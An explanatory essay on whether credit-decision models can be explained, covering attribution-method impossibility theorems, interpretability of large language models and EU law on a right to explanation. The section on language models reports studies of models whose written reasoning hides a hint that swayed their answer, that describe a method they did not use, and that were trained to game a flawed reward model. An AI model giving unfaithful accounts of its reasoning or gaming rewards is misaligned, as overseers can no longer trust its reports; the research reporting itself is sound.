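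Günther and colleagues ask how much a recipient can learn from an explanation that someone has computed perfectly. Their framework starts with $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions that the model could be computing, given what the recipient already knows. An applicant might know, for example, that the lender uses a decision tree. The output for the applicant, $x_0$, narrows $\mathcal{F}$ to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give $x_0$ the same output. The explanation narrows it to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions for which the same explanation is also correct. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of other applicants,

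$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

Here $\mathcal{F}|_S$ contains every pattern of outputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can give to the people in $S$. An informative explanation therefore has some chance, for at least one sample size, of ruling out a pattern that the decision alone left open.

An explanation can rule out a few functions without narrowing the possible outputs for the sampled people. A decision tree's output changes only at its splits, so its gradient is zero for nearly everyone. A gradient of zero rules out trees that split at exactly the applicant's income, but the remaining trees can still give the sampled people any outputs that were possible before.

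The main theorems cover four kinds of explanation and assume that the variables are continuous.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limited slopes that cannot change abruptly; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
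| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if its precision is below 1 | Trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if its precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions, if it may not be the nearest | Trees up to a fixed depth; all of the functions on the left, if it is the nearest |

The proof for gradients is easy to follow with one variable, such as income. Take any differentiable function $g$ that gives the applicant the right output, and any finite sample of other people. None of them has exactly the applicant's income, so there is a distance $r$ within which no one else falls. Within that distance, change the function to

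$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + c\,(x - x_0)\left(1 - \frac{(x - x_0)^2}{r^2}\right)^2$$

and leave it as it was everywhere else. The added term is zero at $x_0$, so the applicant's output stays the same, but it changes the slope there by $c$. Choosing $c$ correctly makes the slope match the explanation. The added term and its slope both fade to zero at distance $r$, so the new function is still differentiable and everyone in the sample keeps their old output. The explanation therefore rules out no pattern of outputs for them. If the slope can only change slowly, the altered stretch has to be wider and will sometimes include other people, which is why gradients become informative for such functions.

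The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each variable's contribution exactly in these models. The applicant learns what their own income contributed, but if the component trees can be arbitrarily deep, an income £1 higher could contribute a completely different amount. Anchors with a precision of 1 and nearest counterfactuals avoid this problem because they guarantee the decision for a whole region. An anchor covers everyone who satisfies its rule, and a nearest counterfactual covers everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is.

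When one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, provided that any anchors do not overlap. Günther and colleagues also show that correlation can make SHAP uninformative even for a very simple class of functions. If two variables always have the same value, a developer can produce any required SHAP values by changing the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, which affects no real person.

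The definition is strict, since an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A trained model may be unlikely to have a spike at exactly one applicant's income, so an explanation that fails this test could still be evidence about how the model behaves. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future research. In another way, the definition sets a low bar. The proof for trees of depth $K$ uses samples of more than $2^K$ people, which means more than 32 at depth five but over a million at depth 20. A boosted model of 500 five-question trees can be equivalent to a single tree 2,500 questions deep. The theorem covers that model too, but with samples of more than $2^{2500}$ people, so it would be of little practical use to an applicant.

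### Would a higher income help?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether someone can tell from an attribution how the output will respond when one variable changes. Their paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Its main theorem covers attributions that are complete, meaning the shares add up to the output minus the baseline average, and linear, meaning each variable in an additive model gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

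A lender could be using either of two models that consider only income. Both give an applicant a score of 0.4 and have an average score of 0.6, so income's SHAP value is −0.2 in each. A slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in the first model but lower it in the second, where higher scores at other incomes keep the average at 0.6. Nobody can tell from the SHAP value which model the lender uses.

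The theorem extends this to any two ways in which the output might respond near the applicant. Someone uses the attribution to guess which of the two the model has. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one of them, specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other, and

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 for each, and no method of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination. The proof requires that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood and that the model can take simple piecewise-linear shapes there, as neural networks of moderate size can.

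This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and explained 20 test cases per network. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising a variable by up to 10% of its range would give a higher average output than lowering it by as much. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but not reliably. The structure of trained models therefore seems to help methods that look only near the case, though it did little for SHAP. This weakens the most pessimistic reading of the informativeness theorems.

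### Stability, fidelity and direct tests

Günther and colleagues suggest giving the recipient information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. Suppose a lender guarantees that its score never changes by more than 0.01 per £1,000 of income, and that it approves scores of 0.60 or more. If the counterfactual is an income of £30,000 with a score of 0.65, any income from £25,000 to £35,000 will also be enough, as long as nothing else changes. The lender would have to be able to prove the limit. Boosted trees have no such limit because their scores jump at each split, so a lender using them would need to report the range of incomes for which the counterfactual holds.

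Reporting fidelity is easier and would expose a bad surrogate, especially if the lender states the error for the applicant's own case. Reporting it doesn't help with the two income models, because −0.2 is exactly right for both.

Another reply is to use post-hoc explanations only for debugging or exploring data, where both Günther and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues accept that they are useful. A developer can treat an odd attribution as a clue and check it by testing the model, but an applicant who has only a letter cannot.

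For a precise question, it may be better to run the model on altered inputs than to use an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to changes in ten variables, if its output cannot change too quickly. The test has no false positives and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time. The refused applicant's question needs far fewer runs. The lender could raise the income in the application by £1,000 at a time and report the first amount at which the model approves the loan.

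## How much of a large language model can be explained?

Suppose the lender uses a large language model to assess its applications. Given a file of several thousand words, the model recommends refusal and generates the reason, "The applicant has been in their current job for only five months." The file also contains a note in which a member of staff wrote, "I'd be inclined to turn this one down." The model's written reason is true and would be a sensible one for refusal, but the recommendation may have depended on the note.

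A lender can test the two-of-three rule on all eight kinds of applicant, but nobody can run the model on every possible file. To find out whether the written reason is the real one, the lender can examine the reasoning the model writes, trace the recommendation back to words in the file, or study the calculation that leads from the file to the recommendation.

### The reasons a model writes

Each token a language model writes can depend only on what came before it. If the model writes "Refuse" and then gives its reason, the reason can't have influenced the recommendation. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it can also justify an answer that something else in the file had already made likely.

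In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1's. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so length and detail don't show that reasoning is a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

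The note in the loan file is much like one of these hints, but the lender's model may mention it at a different rate than early 2025 models mentioned hints in exam questions. The lender could measure this rate by adding the note to 1,000 old files and counting how many recommendations change from approval to refusal. If 200 change, and the written reasons mention the note in 50 of those 200, the rate is 25%.

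Other tests give very different numbers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) planted no hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly each time. They found such rationalisation in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the model that failed to mention most of the hints in Anthropic's test. Chen and colleagues calculated their rate from only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues used all the question pairs. A vendor that advertises a single "faithfulness rate" should therefore have to say what it counted.

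*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and compared them with the model's written explanations. When adding 36 and 59, the model worked out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. In another case, it started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A loan model could produce "only five months in the job" in the same way, by selecting a plausible fact that fits a refusal.

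Written reasoning may also cover less of the calculation in newer models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Tracing the recommendation to words in the file

SHAP, LIME and SPEX need many runs of the model for a long file. A cheaper approach works backwards through a single run. It starts from the difference between the model's scores for "refuse" and "approve":

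$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{refuse}} - \ell_{\text{approve}}$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides this difference among the values in the last layer, then divides each value's share among the values that fed into it, and continues back to the words. In the simplest version, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If a neuron has a share of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 0.6 and 0.3. This gives a number to every word in the file, including "five months" and each word of the note.

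In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a refined version of attribution on real mistakes by small open models. For each mistake, they needed a wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. They found clear pairs for about 196 of 926 failures (21%), with rates ranging from 17% on long tasks for AI agents to 41% on mathematics. The attributions were informative for only some of these pairs.

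The lender's problem is easier in one respect, because the lender knows in advance that the two tokens are "refuse" and "approve". But if the model reasons before it answers, much of the difference may trace back to its own last sentence, such as "refusal therefore seems appropriate", and the lender would then have to trace that sentence too. An attribution also doesn't show how the model interpreted a word. A large number for "five months" is consistent with the written reason, but it is equally consistent with the model taking a recent change of job as a sign that the applicant was young or had just moved to the country.

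### Splitting the model's activity into features

To find out what the model made of "five months", researchers have to look at its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If superposition spreads each concept over many neurons, reading them one by one won't reveal much. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list:

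$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the pattern of activations it adds, and $b$ is a constant. ("Feature" has a different meaning here from an input variable.) Training typically minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature responds to insecure work, the lender can switch it off and see whether the model still recommends refusal.

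The copy is not very good, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the original activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's copy, the language model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to convert the loss in performance into computing power well. The figures are two years old, but they show that a list of familiar-looking features can leave out much of what the model uses.

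The features may also be the wrong ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A specific feature can take over part of a general one, so that the general feature covers something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The lender might find that "insecure work" is spread over dozens of narrower features, and that switching off one of them changes nothing.

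*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* records that in March 2025 DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them a lower priority. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the activations had done better at detecting harmful requests. That result concerns detection, and the list of features a sparse autoencoder produces may still suggest possibilities that nobody would have thought to train a classifier for.

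### Following causes through a replacement model

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues introduced circuit tracing to connect them, and Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information within each word position. It consists of up to 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token. They then run it on one prompt and add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever it deviates from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the words from which each position draws information. On this prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the model. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

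$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. Drawn as a graph, they can run to millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, with another path directly from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers also tested the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. A lender would want the same kind of evidence that "five months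 in the job" led to "unreliable income" and then to "refuse".

The method often fails to deliver it.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts with "satisfying insight" (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | About a quarter |
| Error in reproducing activations (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 21.7% |
| Prompts where the uncorrected replacement chose the same next token (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Time to understand a graph when the method works | 1–2 hours, plus checks |

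The researchers measured the 50% figure only on prompts where the small model was not very confident, so the replacement would presumably match the model more often on ordinary text. The estimate of a quarter is the researchers' own judgement, and even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained analyst taking one to two hours per refusal would need up to 2,000 hours to trace 1,000 refusals, which is more than a working year. If the success rate were the same for loan refusals, about 250 of the applicants would get a satisfying explanation. The rate might well be lower, because loan files are much longer than the prompts in these studies.

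The method also works poorly when a model must recommend one of two options. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that marks text following "(B)". The model relied on attention to identify 1945 as correct, and the method copies attention without explaining it. If the lender's instructions end with "answer refuse or approve", the graph might similarly trace "refuse" to the word in the instructions. The method also works poorly on untidy text. When the researchers used a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on it were error nodes, which have no interpretation.

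A refusal may also depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A loan model might likewise refuse by default unless it detects evidence of steady work. A standard graph shows only active features, so it would not show that this evidence was missing.

Finally, an answer may have no single cause. Lindsey and colleagues saw several mechanisms in almost every prompt. They studied a version of the model that other researchers had deliberately trained to score highly on a flawed scoring system, which favoured chocolate in recipes, among other things. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The path through the features for scoring highly was weak, and several stronger paths led to chocolate from ordinary cooking features. Yet suppressing the scoring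 features changed the answer to "vegetables". The original answer was therefore partly an attempt to score highly and partly a fixed habit of adding chocolate.

Outsiders can also use the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method and that a public library supports open models with about one to four billion parameters. A lender that rents a closed model has no access to its activations, so it would have to ask the provider.

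### Circuits with guarantees

Checking a circuit by switching features on and off covers only the cases someone tries. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably match the network over a whole range of inputs. With the rest of the network fixed at constant values, the circuit $C$ has to satisfy

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of the chosen examples}$$

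where $f_G$ is the full network and $\delta$ is the permitted error. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and have a verification program search for any input on which the two differ by more than $\delta$. A further guarantee covers changes in the values of the parts outside the circuit.

They also distinguish several meanings of "smallest". In their example, a network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1. Given inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first component copies $x_2$ and the next two both copy $x_1$. These three form a correct circuit because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out, and removing any one of the three breaks it. But removing both copies of $x_1$ at once leaves the first component, which is correct on its own. Another correct circuit combines a copy of $x_1$ with a component that compares $x_1$ and $x_2$.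 It shares no component with the single-component circuit, and nothing can be removed from it either. A circuit that is guaranteed to be correct and to have no superfluous parts may therefore not be the only explanation.

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on standard image networks but not on language models. They obtained much stronger guarantees than methods that sample inputs, whose circuits could fail after tiny changes. A small change is also harder to define in a loan file, because a small distance $\varepsilon$ can't describe the difference between "five months" and "five years" as it can the difference between two shades of grey.

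OpenAI has tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how models are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching mark. Sparser weights made the models less capable, although larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. The researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The approach requires training a new model to be interpretable, so a lender can't apply it to a model it already uses.

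### Back to neurons, and on to plain language

Some researchers now doubt that networks need so much untangling. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the main evidence for superposition, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. His company, Goodfire, reports in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) that neurons are mostly inactive, can be described briefly and behave predictably. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, writes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and also points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether this applies to models with undisclosed designs.

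*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written under a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides independent support. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, the lender could avoid the replacement model's errors by not using one, but it would still have to work out how thousands of understandable neurons combined to produce one refusal.

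Anthropic has also tried to produce descriptions that non-experts can read. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies receive more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Applied just before the word "refuse", the method might produce "a borderline applicant whom staff want to reject", which would be a valuable clue about the note.

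But that description would itself be a reason written by a language model. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description could help rebuild the activation while containing false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their case studies by other means. The J++ lens, a tool that needs less computation, identifies the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that, in preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

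The laboratories have become less committed to explaining their models completely. DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. These are decisions about priorities, and Cammarata is more hopeful about the original aim. Still, a lender can hardly promise a complete explanation of a model when the teams with the best access to such models are concentrating on other work.

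### What the lender can say about one refusal

The most reliable evidence about the loan file comes from changing it and running the model again. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the lender needs several runs of each version. Suppose the lender runs the model 20 times on each of four versions and counts the refusals.

| Time in job | Staff note in the file | Staff note removed |
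|---|---|---|
| Five months | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Three years | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

From these numbers, the lender could conclude that both the short time in the job and the note mattered, because the model usually refuses only when both are present. The written reason is therefore true but incomplete, since the model would probably have approved the loan without the note. If the model had also refused 19 times out of 20 with three years in the job, the written reason would have been false. The lender could reach either conclusion with high confidence in 80 runs, without access to the model's internals.

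The lender could be moderately confident in a claim such as "the model treated the short time in the job as a sign of unreliable income" if it found matching features or neurons and suppressing them changed the recommendation. Tracing often fails, so getting this evidence would take luck as well as skill.

The lender could not be confident that nothing else in the file mattered. The file contains hundreds of other facts, including the applicant's name and address, and the lender can test any one of them but not every combination. If a study of the model's internals found no trace of the address, that would be weak evidence that the model ignored it, because current methods miss so much. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that when a safety check finds no problem, this is only slight evidence that none exists.

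All of these tests have to use the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings. If the provider has withdrawn that version by the time the applicant complains, it may be impossible to check the reason.

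## What must be explained under European Union law?

The law determines how much of its knowledge about a model a lender must share with an applicant who asks. The European Union has no single rule on this. A refused borrower may have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on consumer credit and the AI Act. Public bodies also have an older duty to give reasons for their decisions.

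| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | About what | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) | The person the data concern | The logic and likely consequences of automated decisions | Fair and transparent processing |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, on request | The same person | The same matters, including how the controller reached its result | Understanding and contesting the decision |
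| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor, on request | The consumer | The credit assessment and the automated processing in it | Responding and asking for a review |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | How to interpret the output | Appropriate use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, on request | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exercising their rights |
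| Duty to give reasons | Public bodies | The person concerned | The grounds for the decision | Deciding whether to go to court |

### What the GDPR's text provides

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain its aims but are not binding in themselves.)

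A controller may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71 includes one in its longer list of safeguards.

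Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR all contain the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, as a lender does with an application form, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as a credit agency usually does. Both require the controller to provide the information without being asked. Under Article 15 the person can ask for it at any time, including after a refusal, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

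The three articles require this information "at least" for the decisions that Article 22 covers, and Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the lender's computer applies the two-of-three rule and sends out the refusal, Article 22 covers the decision. If a loan officer considers the application afresh and treats the computer's result as one factor among several, it probably doesn't. Article 22 still covers the decision if an officer signs whatever the computer recommends, because the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions don't count a token gesture as human involvement.

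### The dispute over a right to an explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's input features relate to its predictions, so that people could find out which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

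In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR guaranteed only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision. They called this more limited guarantee a "right to be informed".

One of their arguments was that the right to an explanation of a decision appears only in a recital. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the binding article, but the final text left it out of that article.

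They also argued that because a controller must provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, the information can only be about the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it covers the same information. Past practice supported the same reading. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions, yet in 2014 Germany's highest civil court allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret.

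Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later in 2017 with *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They interpreted Articles 13 to 15 according to their purpose, arguing that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is usually not an expert, and should at least enable that person to use their other rights. They saw no need to base the right to explanation on Recital 71, because Articles 13 to 15 are binding.

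Selbst and Powles also doubted that general explanations are separate from explanations of particular decisions. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows how it works and what went into it can work out the decision. This is clearly true of the two-of-three rule, since an applicant who knows the rule also knows why they failed. The argument is much less helpful for a large model such as Kimi K3, because a refused applicant couldn't learn the reason from its public weights. Selbst and Powles could reply that the weights are not meaningful information for that applicant.

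The timing argument was probably the strongest against the right, but it is weaker for Article 15 than for Articles 13 and 14, because a person can use Article 15 after the decision, when there is a result to explain. The text alone did not settle the question, and the courts did not settle it for several years.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide who takes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

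In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's decision counted, neither company might owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could say that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

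The judgment extends Article 22 well beyond refusals that a computer issues by itself. Even if a lender's employee formally makes the decision, the credit agency must provide information about the logic of its score when that score largely determines the result. It remained unclear what this information had to contain until the Court ruled on a case about a phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

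In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had already told her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" to obtain it.

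In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. That seems right even for a very simple model. If someone knew only that the scorecard's ten weights were equal, they would still need to know what the ten variables were and how the scorecard turned a fact such as an address into a number before they could calculate a score. They also would not know what score was required.

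The ruling became final, but CK still had to get it enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application on the ground that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court. That court now had to work out exactly what the agency must disclose, and it appointed an expert, who considered the following to be the minimum:

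- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age range

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the agency should give her a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The rule itself and its results for other people are the two kinds of evidence that could have shown that the refusal letter in the two-of-three example was false.

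The information CK had received, including her score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. It worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could give false answers that nobody could verify. In February 2022 it referred six questions to the Court of Justice, which suspended the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*. The Vienna court then confirmed that *SCHUFA* had not answered its questions.

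### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice started with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between the EU's official languages. The English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful", and the Romanian text has a word for "relevant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text has a word for "procedure" and the Polish text has one for "principles", and the Court used both words in its definition.

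The Court then reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to make the rights in Article 22(3) effective. Under that article, a person subject to an automated decision may express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

In paragraph 57, the Court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and concluded that the article provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had accepted only the first. They were correct that a recital can't create a right by itself, but the Court found the right in Article 15, which is binding. Its reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles.

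Under paragraph 58, the controller has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. Paragraph 66 repeats this in the formal answer to the Vienna court. The explanation must contain relevant information and be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The word "actually" matters most for post-hoc explanations, because a plausible account of a procedure that the controller did not use would not meet this requirement.

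Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release about the case, adds that they must also be able to understand how the controller used that data. The reference to procedure and principles already implies this. Paragraph 61 also doesn't excuse a controller from the duty on the grounds that its processing is complex, so a lender can't defend an uninformative letter by arguing that its language model has trillions of parameters.

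The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It considered a formula alone insufficient, and suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. It also required the agency to explain why the score it had given CK differed from the actual profile. The Vienna court still had to apply this interpretation to the agency's disclosures, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law in such cases but doesn't decide the dispute.

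The judgment gives the refused loan applicant a clear claim against a lender whose computer made the decision, but it doesn't extend the right to every use of a model. Its formal answer concerns automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22(1), so a lender whose staff really decide for themselves can still argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not apply.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

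Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the beginning. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or easy to obtain, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps on the part of its holder. The weights of a commercial scorecard could easily meet this definition. As a rule, Austrian law denied people any access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

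The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that data protection is not an absolute right. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but the controller should not use this as a reason to refuse all information. When access conflicts with those rights, the two must be weighed case by case.

The Court held that the controller can't make this judgement alone. If the controller believes that the information it owes includes a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may order full or partial disclosure or, presumably, let the controller withhold all of the secret part. It can review material without passing it on, and the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy.

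The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The list of scores the expert wanted would have contained such data. The Vienna court had asked whether a judge could check this data without showing it to CK, and the Court's answer does not rule that out.

Austria's general exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR for the same reason. A member state cannot prescribe the result in advance when EU law requires a weighing in each case.

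The judgment doesn't specify how heavily a trade secret should count, so two authorities could reach different results on similar facts. It also doesn't settle who must start the procedure if a lender withholds something and the applicant doesn't complain. But the conflict may arise less often than Dun & Bradstreet suggested, because the applicant is entitled to an intelligible explanation, which a lender can often give without revealing the exact weights.

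### A separate right for borrowers

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers some decisions that the word "solely" excludes from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever an assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it covers decisions by a loan officer who looks at a computer's score and then makes up their own mind.

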